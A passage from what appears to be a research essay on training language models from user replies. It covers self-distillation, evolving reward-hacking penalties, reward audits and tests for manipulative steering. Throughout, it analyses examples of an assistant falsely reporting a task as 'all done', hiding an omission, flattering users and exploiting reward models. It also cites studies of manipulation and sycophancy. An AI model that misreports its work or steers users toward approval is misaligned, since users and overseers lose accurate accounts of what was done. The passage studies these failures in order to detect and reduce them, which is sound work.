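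$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. Training makes a token more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. The researchers write the same idea as a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar\pi(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big).$$

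KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the bar means the update treats the model given the reply as a fixed target. OpenClaw-RL uses the same kind of self-distillation with its hints.

If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, informal words such as "Hey" get large negative values. If the user instead asks what 27 times 4 is, the values are close to zero, so the model learns very little from a change of subject.

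OpenClaw-RL's votes would penalise the message in which the assistant honestly reported leaving fourteen people off a list. Using the content of the user's reply could help here. With self-distillation, a model that had seen the reply in advance would probably have kept the fourteen people. But the update has to cover the step in which the assistant merged the lists. If it covers only the final message, the model may learn to stop mentioning the omission.

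The researchers trained several small models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildChat conversations selected for feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main measures, mostly by a little. Its accuracy at following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9% to 46.1%) but got worse at hard maths and coding questions (9.0% to 7.8%). When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B improved less and also got worse at the hard questions.

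Other teams gained less from using replies this way. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li and colleagues used the method to train two models on simulated feedback. One model's average score rose from 49.2 to 49.6, and the other's fell from 49.8 to 48.7. The scores reached 55.9 and 53.2 with their own version, which first splits each reply into corrections that any good answer must satisfy, optional preferences, and parts with nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues found that using the content of feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

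Splitting the reply may also reduce the reward for flattery. "Great, thanks" doesn't mention any property of the work, so the model should learn nothing from it under Li and colleagues' rules. A model that falsely said "all done" would then gain nothing from the user's thanks, though it would still avoid the correction that an honest message might prompt. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and their simulated users were unusually helpful, giving fully usable feedback in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% of real tasks.

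### Does self-distillation remove the influence incentive?

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* doesn't examine this question, but its appendix contains an idealised model that allows a rough answer. Suppose that the model takes account of the user's reply exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. For a whole message, the training signal is then

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(o \mid x, y)}{p(o \mid x)}.$$

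The right-hand side compares how likely the reply is after this message with how likely it is after the model's messages in general. Its average over the replies to this message is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The researchers interpret it as the user's hidden reward minus a correction term, but this also requires assuming that users choose replies according to how much they value them. Without that assumption, the formula only measures how much the message changes what the user says.

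The failed booking shows what could follow, again with invented numbers. Suppose 90% of users say thanks after message B, the false "all done", and 10% do after the honest message A. The others complain. If the model sends B only 1% of the time, thanks follow 10.8% of its messages overall. B's average signal is then

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.108} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.892} \approx 1.7,$$

while A's is almost zero, so training makes B more common. If the model sends B 99% of the time, the figures swap and training favours A. At equal shares, they tie. In this idealised case, the method doesn't chase thanks as a next-turn reward does, but it would still make an honest model less honest.

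This calculation applies to the version used in the experiments, which updates only the words in the message. The loss as written also covers words the model could have used but didn't. With that loss, the update to B would depend mainly on the complaints that A had drawn, and with these numbers B would become rarer. The researchers show that the two versions agree on average when the reply is fixed, but here the reply depends on the message. An apparently minor choice in the algorithm could therefore determine whether training encourages steering.

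Real language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so only an experiment could settle the question. The published experiments can't, because the WildChat users were replying to other models and the simulated users in the personalisation tests cared only about style. The researchers warn that users may encourage evasive or misleading answers, and that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the reply.

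Self-distillation can still lead to reward hacking, even though it has no separate reward model. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied models that learn from a teacher model's probabilities, which act as a reward. In one set-up, the answers the teacher favoured most were more often correct. In another, they were less often correct, and training collapsed unless the researchers masked the bad answers or started from a cleaner model.

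### Penalties for tricks as they appear

A developer who keeps an ordinary reward can subtract points for behaviour that exploits it. A fixed list of tricks soon goes out of date, so Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, built a system that adds to the list during training. Every five steps, a large language model examines 32 recent answers and can propose one new penalty for a pattern that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

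$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered}).$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either replies to counselling patients or short stories, and used outside tests to see whether the writing really improved:

| Outside test | Reward model alone, best → end | With penalties, best → end |
|---|---:|---:|
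| Counselling | 3.69 → 3.39 | 3.92 → 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 → 56.0 | 62.1 → 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward kept rising while quality fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The counselling model trained with penalties also picked up "Okay", until a penalty for it was added. A trick that has no penalty can spread, and Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't act before a trick appears.

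The model also held longer conversations, giving up to four counselling replies with a simulated patient answering in between. The reward model could now read the earlier replies and might have marked down repetition, but reward still rose as quality fell. Some of the tricks were the same as before, such as asking several questions in one reply. Penalties again kept quality high.

Retraining the reward model didn't solve the problem either. The researchers added about 15,000 comparisons in which the better answer avoided the known tricks, but the policy then exploited the new reward model in mostly different ways. This is fairly strong evidence that nobody can list every trick in advance, though it comes from one task and one kind of reward model.

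All these experiments used a reward model to score the counsellor's messages, not the patient's reactions, so they show how to suppress tricks that fool a reward model. Tricks that work on particular people would be harder to catch, because the system accepts a new penalty only if the pattern turns up in answers to at least two of 16 sampled prompts. If 2% of users were gameable, as in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, only about 4% of those samples would include two or more of them. The system also drops a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it, and about half the 32-prompt training batches would include no gameable user. Sampling more prompts, or deliberately including vulnerable users, would help.

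In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use two models to find weaknesses in the reward model before the main training begins. One searches for answers that exploit the reward model, and the other learns to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activity. During the main training, the second model reduces the reward for suspicious answers. This reduced sycophancy, padding and cheating on code more than competing methods did, while preserving performance. The method may catch tricks that no person has described, provided the first model finds something similar. But, like Meta's limit on optimisation, it doesn't help when the reward model correctly predicts that users will thank the assistant for falsely saying a task is done.

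### Checking approval against the outcome

A developer who has only the training record may be unable to find such cases. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for training in which an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer. If the check would give the same verdicts in a world where every accepted answer is correct and in a world where some are wrong, the training records look the same, and no analysis of them can tell the two worlds apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also losing correct ones.

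The argument seems to apply to users who can't see the outcome. "All merged and ready to use!" followed by "Great, thanks" looks the same in the log whether or not the merge dropped fourteen people. The argument applies less well to users who find out later and complain, because the log includes their complaints.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers against the truth and using the results to push the model away from wrong answers and towards correct ones. They prove that this works if the push is strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward. In their test with a language model, correctness had been falling as reward rose, and the audits reversed the fall. The theory assumes that the check that accepts answers never rejects a correct one, but users sometimes do. Still, an assistant's developer can often audit with little effort, for example by comparing what the assistant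 told the user with the booking tool's record.

Audits also show that approval can be a poor measure of success. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%), so their approval gave no indication of whether the agent had succeeded. Among the conversations with deliberately weakened agents, the highest-rated one broke off in the middle of the task.

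A language model that judged only how the conversation felt did little better. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% had failed, as had 32.7% of those the model rated satisfying. When the model could also see the customer's goal and the agent's tool use, the second figure fell to 20.0%. The raters were observers rather than customers with something at stake, so the exact figures may not apply to real users. Still, the comparison suggests that giving a judge better evidence can help more than making it better at reading people's moods.

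To detect steering, a developer could audit the assistant's work and track the share of failed tasks for which users thank it. If that share rises during training, the model is getting more approval for the same failures. Wen and colleagues similarly measured how often people accepted wrong answers before and after training.

### The same conversation, with and without the phrase

An audit can reveal that users approve of failed work, but not which words persuaded them, though chat logs offer clues. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These figures don't show that such messages prolonged the conversations, because people who are already absorbed may both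 invite them and stay longer.

A cleaner test changes only the phrase. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used this approach in the opposite direction, testing how a person's wording affects an assistant. The researchers kept the conversation history fixed, rewrote one of the person's messages and compared the assistant's next turn after each version. They chose this over simulating whole conversations because the simulated ones had differed from real ones.

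A developer could test an assistant's influence by comparing a simulated user's replies with and without the sentence "You must be relieved it is done", while keeping the history and the quality of the work the same. Suppose that in 100 conversations, adding the sentence changes a neutral reply to thanks 20 times and thanks to a neutral reply 5 times. The McNemar test, which was used in the wording study, uses only those 25 changed pairs. If the sentence had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

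With real people, the developer would have to show each version of a message to a different, randomly chosen group, because reading one version would affect how a person replies to the next. The test should include both successful and failed tasks, because some statements, such as "I left out fourteen entries", should change replies. If a phrase draws as much extra thanks after failures as after successes, the thanks become less informative, and training on those replies is hard to justify.

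The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues on manipulative goodbyes came closest to this test with people. No published study appears to have run such a comparison on the same chatbot before and after training on users' replies. Doing so would show whether training had increased the model's influence.

Counting suspicious phrases is easier but isn't a good substitute. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of a model's responses when its instructions explicitly steered it towards them and in 8.8% otherwise. Some cues were correlated with changes in people's beliefs, but the results were mixed, so a model could use fewer recognisable tricks without being less influential.

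Detection could also protect users during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an AI agent that was trying to make their view of a topic more negative. Without warnings, their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's goal on a 100-point scale. When the interface pointed out manipulative tactics as they occurred, the shift was 3.3 points. The experiment measured beliefs, not replies, and didn't train the agent on either. But if such warnings also made users less likely to reward manipulation, a model would gain less from it in training. Warnings would help less with a false "all done", because it contains no recognisable tactic and looks just like a true one.
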